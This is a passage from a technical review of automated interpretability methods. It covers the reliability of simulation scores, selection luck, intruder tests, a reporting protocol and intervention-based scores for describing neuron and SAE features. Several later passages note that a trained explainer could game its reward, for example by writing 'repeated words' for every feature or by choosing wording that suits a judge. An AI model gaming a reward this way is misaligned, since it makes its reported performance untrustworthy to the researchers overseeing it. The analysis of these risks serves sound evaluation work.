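The researchers conclude that averages are stable in most conditions and hide this instability. For Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.74 with one explainer and 0.75 with the other, and it stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 across the four wordings. But across the five draws of excerpts, it was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The averages for Apertus were almost the same, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in the same order.

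Random variation that was independent across features can't explain this pattern, because it would mostly cancel out over 150 or more features. Something must have moved all the scores in a draw together, and the published results don't make clear what it was. This shared shift explains only part of the instability. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, subtracting each draw's average would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

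The researchers' scoring method may also have added noise. They describe the score as a correlation over tokens, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per text. Correlations over ten pairs of unrelated numbers vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.33, and those over twenty pairs with a standard deviation of 0.23. Within each draw, the scores varied by 0.21 to 0.35.

Choi and colleagues found much better agreement between scores: for 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions' scores on two separate sets of excerpts were "highly correlated". They picked both sets by the same rule, didn't rewrite the descriptions in between, and used up to 2,375 tokens for each score. Simulation scores can therefore be reliable, but their reliability has to be measured for each set-up.

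### Using one description's score as a reward

The redrawing result is less worrying for training than it first appears, because training compares descriptions of the same feature, while the ICC depends heavily on differences between features. If the simulator scores all of a feature's candidate descriptions on the same excerpts, an unusually hard set lowers every score and may not change the ranking. If each candidate gets its own excerpts, the reward will partly measure how easy its excerpts were.

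The paraphrase result is less reassuring. The ICC was high mainly because scores differed so much between features. The published figures imply that scores for paraphrases of the same description had a standard deviation of about 0.12 on both models, including any randomness in the simulator. The difference between two paraphrases' scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a gap of 0.10 in a preference pair could easily reflect wording alone.

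Random errors slow training, but unlike a consistent preference for certain wording, they largely cancel out over thousands of features, especially if developers use new excerpts at each step.

One score is also weak grounds for accepting or rejecting a particular description. Averaging over $m$ draws of excerpts raises the reliability from $R$ to

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}.$$

Going from 0.12 to 0.75, which the ETH researchers regard as good, would take 22 draws. Longer or more varied excerpts would probably be a better use of the same compute.

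### The luck of the best candidate

Best-of-k selection makes random variation look like a gain. Suppose an explainer writes 25 equally good descriptions of a neuron, and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation is independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen description will look about 0.10 better than the rest, an advantage that will disappear when the descriptions are scored on new excerpts.

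The apparent gain grows with the number of candidates, from 0.06 for the best of 5 to 0.11 for the best of 50. An explainer that gets 50 attempts can therefore outscore one that gets 5 even if their descriptions are equally good.

In practice, some candidates really are better, so less of the winner's lead is luck. Let $q$ be the standard deviation of true quality, $e$ that of luck, and $c_k$ the expected highest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected fall on new excerpts is

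$$\text{fall} = c_k\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{q^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $q = 0.10$, $e = 0.05$ and 25 candidates, this gives 0.044. Choi and colleagues measured a drop of 0.04 between the excerpts they used for selection and the final test excerpts, so luck of about this size would explain it. Other combinations of $q$ and $e$ would fit equally well. This comparison also can't detect a simulator's bias toward certain wording, because the same simulator scores both sets of excerpts.

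A fall of 0.04 is two-thirds of the explainer's 0.06 lead over the human expert, though it is small relative to the average score of 0.61. Choi and colleagues compared the explainer with the expert on the test excerpts, but they measured almost everything else on the selection excerpts. That includes the curve of best score against number of samples, so some of the rise it shows is presumably luck.

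They say that testing the best description of every neuron would have taken 116 GPU-hours. At the price they paid for simulation, that is about $210, or 4% of what they spent on scoring candidates. A random sample of neurons would cost less and be enough to estimate the fall in score.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a guarantee that doesn't assume normally distributed luck. It applies to several scores, and the simplest case is accuracy, the share of inputs on which a description and a neuron agree. With $n$ random test inputs and $k$ candidates, every measured accuracy is within

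$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 for one candidate, 0.059 for 25 and 0.073 for 1,000. Adding candidates thus widens the margin slowly, while halving it takes four times as many inputs.

The guarantee doesn't directly apply to simulation scores, which are correlations over neighbouring tokens in mostly top-activating excerpts. It is also weaker for precision and recall when a concept is rare, because only inputs that contain the concept or activate the neuron count towards $n$.

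Yan and colleagues also resample the test inputs many times and repeat the selection on each sample. The selected descriptions form a set of plausible answers for the neuron. Developers building training data could resample the scoring excerpts in the same way. If a different candidate is selected each time, the neuron's "best" description is largely a matter of chance, and they could leave it out of the data.

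### Poor descriptions and features without one meaning

A low score may also result from the feature itself, because some features have no coherent pattern to describe. Comparisons between explainers therefore depend on which features are included. If half the features score 0.60 and the other half 0.10, the average is 0.35, and dropping the second half would raise it to 0.60.

The intruder test evaluates a feature without a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) give a person or a language model five short texts. Four activate the feature at a similar strength and have their active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it and has random tokens marked. The task is to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

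Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the other texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activation range. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did worse on the same features, but its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, so a model that small isn't a suitable judge.

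Comparing intruder accuracy with the simulation score helps to show why a description scores badly. If people can spot the intruder, the feature has a recognisable pattern that the explainer or the simulator has missed. If they can't, a better explainer probably won't help.

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating text from the strongest ones 51% of the time. It shouldn't be able to do this if a feature has one meaning and is simply on or off. When a feature's weakly and strongly activating texts can be told apart, a description can be right about strong activations and wrong about weak ones.

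*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that the test can miss context. The paper studied SAE features of a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the intruder in 34.3% of trials. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked did slightly better, at 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule.

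The judge could therefore succeed without using the surrounding protein. Similarly, for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't", a judge could reject any text whose marked word isn't "stop". Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same amino acid marked, a form of hard negative.

A low score can be misleading too. When Claude's answers were initially limited to 16 tokens, it scored 17% on 20 features whose meaning the researchers already knew. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without those known cases, the researchers might have blamed the features for the low score. Another feature scored 42%, just below the pass mark, although independent annotations agreed with its description as a detector of zinc-binding sites.

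Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had people look for the source of each failure. Their tool shows a feature's activating texts beside descriptions from three explainers and three automatic scores for each. It separates the diagnosis into three steps:

1. Compare similar features, to find pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta" except for "state", which had its own feature. Each description was accurate, so only a comparison revealed the problem.
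2. Decide whether the descriptions match the activating texts.
3. If they don't, decide whether the descriptions missed a pattern in the wording, missed one in the context, or had no pattern to find.

Three experts each spent about two hours on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. They labelled 138 to 168 cases by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. Only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the descriptions missed. If these figures are roughly right, a better explainer could fix only a small share of the failures.

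The figures are approximate, however. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features made by one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, a score averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier, which produced most of the labels, scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts also disagreed about which kind of pattern the descriptions had missed. One expert put 70 features in the wording category, and another put 1,187.

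Automatic scores were a poor substitute for this inspection. Among the reference features without a coherent pattern, a rule based only on score thresholds classed 58% as well explained. The rule was lenient because it accepted an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that random guessing gives. A stricter threshold would have rejected more of the features without a pattern, but also more of the good descriptions.

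### A protocol for reporting a gain

The following procedure would rule out most of the errors above when researchers test whether a newly trained explainer writes better descriptions than the old one.

1. **Fix the features in advance.** Choose a random sample that neither explainer trained on, and keep every feature in the main result. Run the intruder test on them, with some features of known meaning as a control, and report the gain on coherent features separately.
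2. **Give both explainers the same number of attempts.** Select the best candidate on one set of excerpts, then score only that candidate on a fresh set. Report both scores, so that readers can see the fall.
3. **Score both explainers on the same excerpts and compare them feature by feature.** For each feature, subtract the old score from the new one, then report the average difference and its confidence interval.
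4. **Repeat the final scoring on several independent draws of excerpts.** Five is a reasonable start. Keep the descriptions fixed, and report the gain in each draw as well as the average.
5. **Use one fixed simulator throughout, then repeat the comparison with an independent one.** The second simulator should have had no part in training or selection.

The third step can make a small gain detectable. Suppose each explainer's scores on the same 300 features have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the new explainer's average is 0.03 higher, treating the two sets as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the gain from about −0.02 to 0.08. Using the paired differences narrows it to about 0.015 to 0.045, because they remove the variation in how hard the features are to describe.

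Pairing also removes any shift that affects both explainers equally, such as a change in the ETH averages from one draw to the next. But the interval reflects only the variation from the choice of features. If the gain is 0.05 in one draw of excerpts and −0.02 in another, a narrow interval from either draw would be misleading.

For the fifth step, the second simulator should confirm the gain itself, not just agree with the first about which features score well. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, rescored its descriptions with GPT-5 after using GPT-5-mini, and the correlations between the two were 0.81 to 0.94. Two judges could agree this well about features and still disagree about a gain of 0.03.

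The ETH researchers also recommend publishing the corpus, the rule for choosing excerpts, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability. They suggest a minimum ICC of 0.5 and an overlap between the top-ranked features of at least twice the level expected by chance. These thresholds matter most when selecting individual features by score. An average gain can still be real when they aren't met, provided it holds up across draws.

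## Testing and training descriptions with interventions

A description can cover both what activates a neuron or feature and how it affects the subject model's output. A gain in simulation score supports only the first part, even if the gain holds up on new excerpts and with a second simulator. To test the second part, researchers have to intervene by changing the neuron or feature directly and observing what the model does.

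A feature's effect can be easy to describe even when its activations are not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely but is active on texts with no simple pattern. A description of when this feature is active has to summarise what the model has computed up to that point, while a description of its effect only has to name the words. They argue that effects may also be easier to describe as models become more capable.

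### Ablation scoring

OpenAI's 2023 work included an early test of this kind, ablation scoring. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* adapts the method to image models and gives the formula. The researchers run the subject model three times on each text. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, rescaled to the neuron's usual range. In the third, they replace them with the neuron's average activation. The score compares how far the two altered runs move the output:

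$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{sim}}(x),\,p(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{mean}}(x),\,p(x)\big)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's normal output, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{mean}}$ are the outputs with simulated and average activations. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations reproduced the normal output exactly, and 0 means that they did no better than the average activations.

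The ablation score depends mostly on the correlation $r$ between predicted and real activations. After the best rescaling, the predictions leave a fraction $1-r^2$ of the activation's variance unexplained. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error, so the ablation score should be about $r^2$ if the neuron matters about equally everywhere. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 would give scores of about 0.36 and 0.09.

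The version for image models uses the absolute change in the classifier's loss, which grows in proportion to the error, so the expected score becomes $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The best method in the paper had an average correlation of 0.377, for which this formula gives 0.074, and its measured ablation score was 0.073. For the second-best method, which had a correlation of 0.292, the formula gives 0.044 and the measured score was 0.043. The formula is less accurate for three older methods with correlations below 0.2. OpenAI had found that most descriptions scored close to 0 on random text, as expected from their low correlations.

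Ablation scoring also doesn't test the second claim. The simulator predicts only when the neuron is active, and the effect comes from running the model itself. In OpenAI's example, the description "full stops" would score almost 1 even though it doesn't describe what the neuron does. Ablation scoring improves on correlation by giving more weight to errors that change the output.

### How much the highest activations matter

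That weighting could make a large difference if much of a neuron's effect occurs outside the excerpts that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 pictures. They then added up the changes, starting with the pictures that activated the neuron most.

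| Pictures included, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 100 pictures each have about eight times the average effect, but they are only 0.2% of the total, so a description based on them leaves out nearly everything the neuron does. For example, one neuron activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dogs, but existing methods described only the snow.

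These percentages don't carry over to SAE features. A ResNet neuron activates at least slightly on most pictures, while an SAE feature is already at zero on most tokens, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. More of a feature's effect must therefore come from the small share of text where it is active. But weak activations are much more common than strong ones in that text, and their combined effect could still be large. Simulation scores rarely test these weak activations.

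### Testing GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested both claims on GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. In their "observational mode", they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a set of words and phrases and looked for two kinds of error.

To find descriptions that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on it. To find descriptions that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each token fitted the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

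On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of what activated the neurons. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was active on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions taken from randomly chosen neurons had an F1 score of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the neurons' own descriptions, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about the neurons.

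Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The new test also counts any activation above zero, while a simulation score depends mostly on large activations, so some of the missing 50% may be weak activity that has little effect on the simulation score.

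In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron to handle the concept in the neuron's description. They wrote tasks in which the right answer depends on the concept. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They recorded the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then set the neuron to that value while the model ran on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

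A single neuron is unlikely to carry a whole concept, so they grouped neurons with similar descriptions. Four groups, for numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. The tasks included converting units, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers chose neurons in three ways and compared how often swapping their activations produced the expected answer:

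- **By description:** the neurons whose descriptions named the concept with the highest scores.
- **At random:** the same number of neurons, chosen without regard to their descriptions.
- **By activation:** the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens in the test inputs and least active on the other tokens.

Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Those described as being about numbers did better than random, but still far worse than neurons chosen by activation. So looking up the neurons that GPT-4 described as being about verbs would barely help someone edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs.

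Like the descriptions, the third method relied only on what activates a neuron, yet it found neurons that matter, though it had the advantage of using the test inputs. In the first layer, the fifth of neurons most closely tied to the concept produced 80% of the effect. The gap between activation and effect therefore can't fully explain why the descriptions failed. Many of them must also have been wrong about activation, as the 64% and 50% figures suggest.

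Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, though they acknowledge that an untested task might give a different result. The "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues later found in Llama, a different model, is a counterexample.

### Scoring the effect on generated text

Huang and colleagues had to write a task for each concept, which isn't practical for millions of features. Paulo and colleagues automated the test by giving a language model the text that the subject model generates during an intervention. Computing their intervention score takes four steps.

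1. Collect 40 texts that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature is active. Keep ten for writing the description and 30 for scoring it.
2. On the ten texts, add the feature's decoder direction to the internal state at the last token, and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. An explainer writes a description from these lists.
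3. Let the subject model continue each of the 30 texts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once while adding the decoder direction at every step.
4. Give each continuation to a scorer model, and measure how probable it finds the description as a statement of what the passage contains more of than usual.

If $\mathbf{z}$ is the description, $i$ a continuation written during the intervention and $g$ a normal one, the score is

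$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid g)\big]\Big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the 30 texts and $p$ is the scorer's probability. Suppose the scorer gives the description "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after a normal continuation and 0.06 after an altered one. That text contributes log 3, or 1.10. A description unrelated to the feature's effect should contribute about zero.

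A strong enough intervention makes the model write the same words after every prompt, and almost any explainer could describe that effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the intervention. They adjust the amount added to each feature until the divergence is within about 10% of a target.

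SAE features scored higher than random directions, and their descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features, so the score depends on a feature's particular effect. Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones. In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The researchers conclude that some features look uninterpretable only because nobody has described their effects. This comparison used two descriptions per feature, one written from activating texts and one from the effects, so it doesn't show how a single description would do on both tests.

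The comparison with normal text could also become a weakness if the score were used as a reward. Strongly altered models often repeat themselves, so a description such as "repeated words" would fit the altered text better than the normal text for many features, and an explainer could learn to write it for all of them. Comparing with text written while a *different* feature is amplified would remove most of this advantage.

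### Input and output scores

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) uses such a comparison and scores the two claims separately. He et al. applied both scores to SAEExplainer, which they trained with DPO to favour descriptions when texts generated from them strongly activate the feature.

For the **input score**, a language model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The researchers take the feature's highest activation in each text, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five texts than for the second five. This test is lenient towards imprecise descriptions, since one weak activation can be enough to pass. But the description fails if the feature stays inactive on all ten texts, because both averages are then zero.

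For the **output score**, the researchers hold one feature at a high value while the subject model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do this for the described feature and for two random features, at strengths chosen to change the output by similar amounts. A judge model reads the description and the three sets of text, presented in random order, and chooses the set that fits the description best, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

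The table gives the percentage of 300 new features per layer whose descriptions passed.

| Subject model and layer | Input: default label | Input: SAEExplainer | Output: default label | Output: SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 62.7 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
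| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 67.3 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 38.3 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 38.3 |

The default labels did reasonably well on the output test in five of the six layers, although GPT-4o-mini wrote them from activating texts alone. This is probably because many features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, promote the same subject that activates them, so a description of what activates them also passes the output test. For the Pythia feature that is active on function words and promotes "she", a correct description of the activating texts should do no better than a guess. The output score therefore can't show whether an explainer has learned to describe effects unless the test includes enough features that promote something different from what activates them.

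On layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, the default labels scored 33.0%, no better than guessing. SAEExplainer scored 38.3% there, slightly below GPT-5's 40.0%. On the other five layers, it scored 1 to 8 points higher than the better of GPT-5 and Claude.

### What an activation reward does for effects

SAEExplainer's reward doesn't measure effects on the output, so any gain in output score is a side effect of training. For layer 15 of Llama, He and colleagues found that the first round of DPO raised the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by 5.

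Part of this difference comes from the scales. Guessing gives an output score of 33%, which leaves 67 points above chance, so a gain of 5 is equivalent to 7.5 on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The gain is also uncertain. On the same layer, the finished explainer's output score was 6.7 points higher than the default labels', with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.7, and an interval that wide around the 5-point gain would include zero. The first round therefore improved the output score much less than the input score, and may not have improved it at all.

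The gap between the input and output scores widens in late layers. When He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, both scores were highest about 30% of the way through the model and dipped in the middle. From 70% to 90% of the way through, the input score stayed above 80% while the output score fell to its lowest point. The researchers conclude that the effects of deep features are harder to describe.

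Paulo and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation. They also studied Gemma 2 9B and found that features' effects were easier to describe in later layers. But their explainer was given the tokens that each intervention made more likely, while He and colleagues rewarded theirs for describing what activates a feature. Late features may have effects that are easy to describe but differ from what activates them, in which case an explainer trained on activation would describe the activation and miss the effects. The two papers used different SAEs and scores, so this remains a hypothesis. Someone could test it by writing new descriptions of SAEExplainer's late features based on their effects, then computing the output score again.

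Selecting descriptions more strictly by activation can also lower the output score. When He and colleagues sampled more candidate descriptions per feature, the output score fell and the input score hardly changed. If they are right that this selection narrows the descriptions' meaning, adding candidates or rounds of training won't fix the output score, and the reward would have to include the feature's effects on the model's output.

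### Training a model to predict interventions

Li and colleagues trained explainers directly on the results of interventions, using activation patching. They gave the subject model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. They then ran the model on a matching prompt about Rome, copied its internal state at one token and one block of layers, and inserted that state into the run on Paris. This changed the answer to Italy in some cases but not in others.

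The explainer receives the original prompt, the location of the change and the inserted state, which the researchers put into the explainer's prompt as a vector. It has to predict whether the subject model's most likely answer would change, and what the answer would be. The target comes from running the experiment, so training needs no simulator, judge or existing labels.

| Subject model | Explainer | Exact match | Exact match without the inserted state |
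|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | – |

Training made a large difference, and each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But when the researchers trained an explainer without showing it the inserted state, exact match fell by only 3 to 4 points (last column), so most of what the explainer learned must come from the prompt and the location of the change.

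Li and colleagues balanced the examples so that the answer changed about half the time, but the location of a change still goes a long way toward predicting whether the answer changes. In the test data for Llama, changing the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers altered the answer in 449 of 478 cases, while changing a token of the phrase "is the capital of" in the last eight layers altered it in 22 of 370.

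A rule that uses only the type of token and the block of layers, and predicts the more common outcome in the training data for each combination, would have a macro-F1 of about 74% for whether the answer changes, based on the published counts. (This estimate treats all the listed answers except the original one as the same type, because the prompt doesn't show which of them the inserted state favours.) The explainer trained without the inserted state did no better than this rule, at 73.9%. The full explainer scored 77.5%, so the inserted state added about 4 points.

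The general pattern is still true of how Llama works. But an explainer has to describe what each particular feature does, and it can get a high overall score while doing this poorly. A test set in which the location doesn't predict the outcome would measure this ability better.

### Preferences from edited responses

Interventions can also supply preference pairs for DPO. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to explain reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. Its explainer reads a high-scoring and a low-scoring response to the same prompt and names behaviours that may raise the score. For each behaviour, a language model adds it to the low-scoring response and removes it from the high-scoring one. The behaviour goes into the preferred set if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The rest go into the rejected set.

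The researchers tried three explainers on each of three reward models. DPO raised the share of behaviours that passed both tests by 5 to 16 percentage points, to between 38% and 48%. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass. As with SAEExplainer, the test closely resembles the reward. But the explanations also became more useful for predicting which response the reward model preferred, and in the best case accuracy rose from 74% to 92%.

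The edits change text rather than the reward model's internal state, so the model only processes ordinary responses. Editing text wouldn't isolate the effect of a feature, because any edit that changes one feature's activation will also change many others.

### A possible reward for describing effects

The methods above could be combined into a reward for explainers of features. The explainer would write a description in two parts, one saying what activates the feature and one saying what becomes more likely when it is amplified. A simulator would score the first part. For the second, a judge would read only that part and give a probability to each of $n$ sets of text, one written with the right feature amplified and the others with different features amplified. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the right set, the reward for the second part could be

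$$R_{\text{out}} = \frac{\log(n\,p)}{\log n}.$$

The reward is 0 if the judge guesses, assigning each set a probability of $1/n$, and 1 if it assigns the correct set a probability of 1. Keeping the two parts separate prevents a good description of the activating texts from earning credit for the effect.

This reward could take less compute than SAEExplainer's. With 5,000 features and six candidate descriptions each, SAEExplainer's reward requires 120,000 new texts per round, because every candidate needs its own four. The amplified texts depend only on the feature, so researchers could generate them once and use them for every candidate in every round. With 30 texts per feature, that would be 150,000 short texts, plus 30,000 judgements per round. Finding the right strength would add 1.5 million short runs if researchers tried ten strengths on 30 prompts per feature, which is still less than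 0.3% of the number of excerpts that Choi and colleagues simulated.

**Features with no visible effect.** Many features may not change the output in a way that a short text reveals. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to look for visible effects. They multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final internal state into a logit, or score, for every token. They checked whether the ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one feature's top tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

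About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed, although the share depends on the thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Liu and Deng then set features to zero on the texts that activated them most. This changed the top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, for features that had passed, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features that had failed.

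The features that failed the test may still have an effect, because the test covered only each feature's own top token, and a feature can instead affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. But a judge reading short continuations would probably miss that effect, so the reward for these features would be mostly noise.

Because the reward uses a logarithm, an unfounded claim scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. Suppose a feature has no visible effect, but the explainer invents one that leads the judge to give one of three sets a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The reward is 0.80 when the favoured set is correct, which happens a third of the time, and −1.10 otherwise, for an average of −0.46. If the explainer wrote "no consistent effect" and the judge gave all three sets equal probability, the reward would be 0.

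**Unnatural internal states.** Holding a feature at a high value for a whole text may put the model into a state it never reaches on its own, and the resulting text may not reflect what the feature normally does. Fixing the KL divergence controls how much the output changes but doesn't keep the internal state realistic. It can even make the problem worse, because a feature with little natural influence needs a much larger push to reach the same divergence. Researchers could limit the push to the feature's highest natural activation and leave out features that don't reach the target divergence.

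Setting a feature to zero where it is naturally active, as Liu and Deng did, avoids extreme values, but the effect is usually smaller, and other features may compensate for the missing one. Using both amplification and zeroing on a sample would show whether the amplified effects are a reasonable guide to the natural ones.

**The judge's errors.** A judge may choose a set of texts because it shares a word with the description, even if the description gets the effect wrong. This is more likely when the comparison texts come from random features, because those texts are usually about something else and a vague description such as "legal terms" is enough to pick out the right set. Texts from features with similar decoder directions would be hard negatives. An explainer could also learn wording that suits the judge, as it can with a simulator, so the final test should use a different judge.

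For some features, researchers could replace the judge with a direct measurement. The explainer would name the tokens it expects to become more likely, and the reward would be how much their probability rises when the feature is amplified slightly. This works best for features like the one for "freezer" and "ice", but researchers can already read those tokens from the weights without any training. An explainer would be more useful for features whose effects depend on later layers or take several words to appear, but the judge is hardest to replace for those features.
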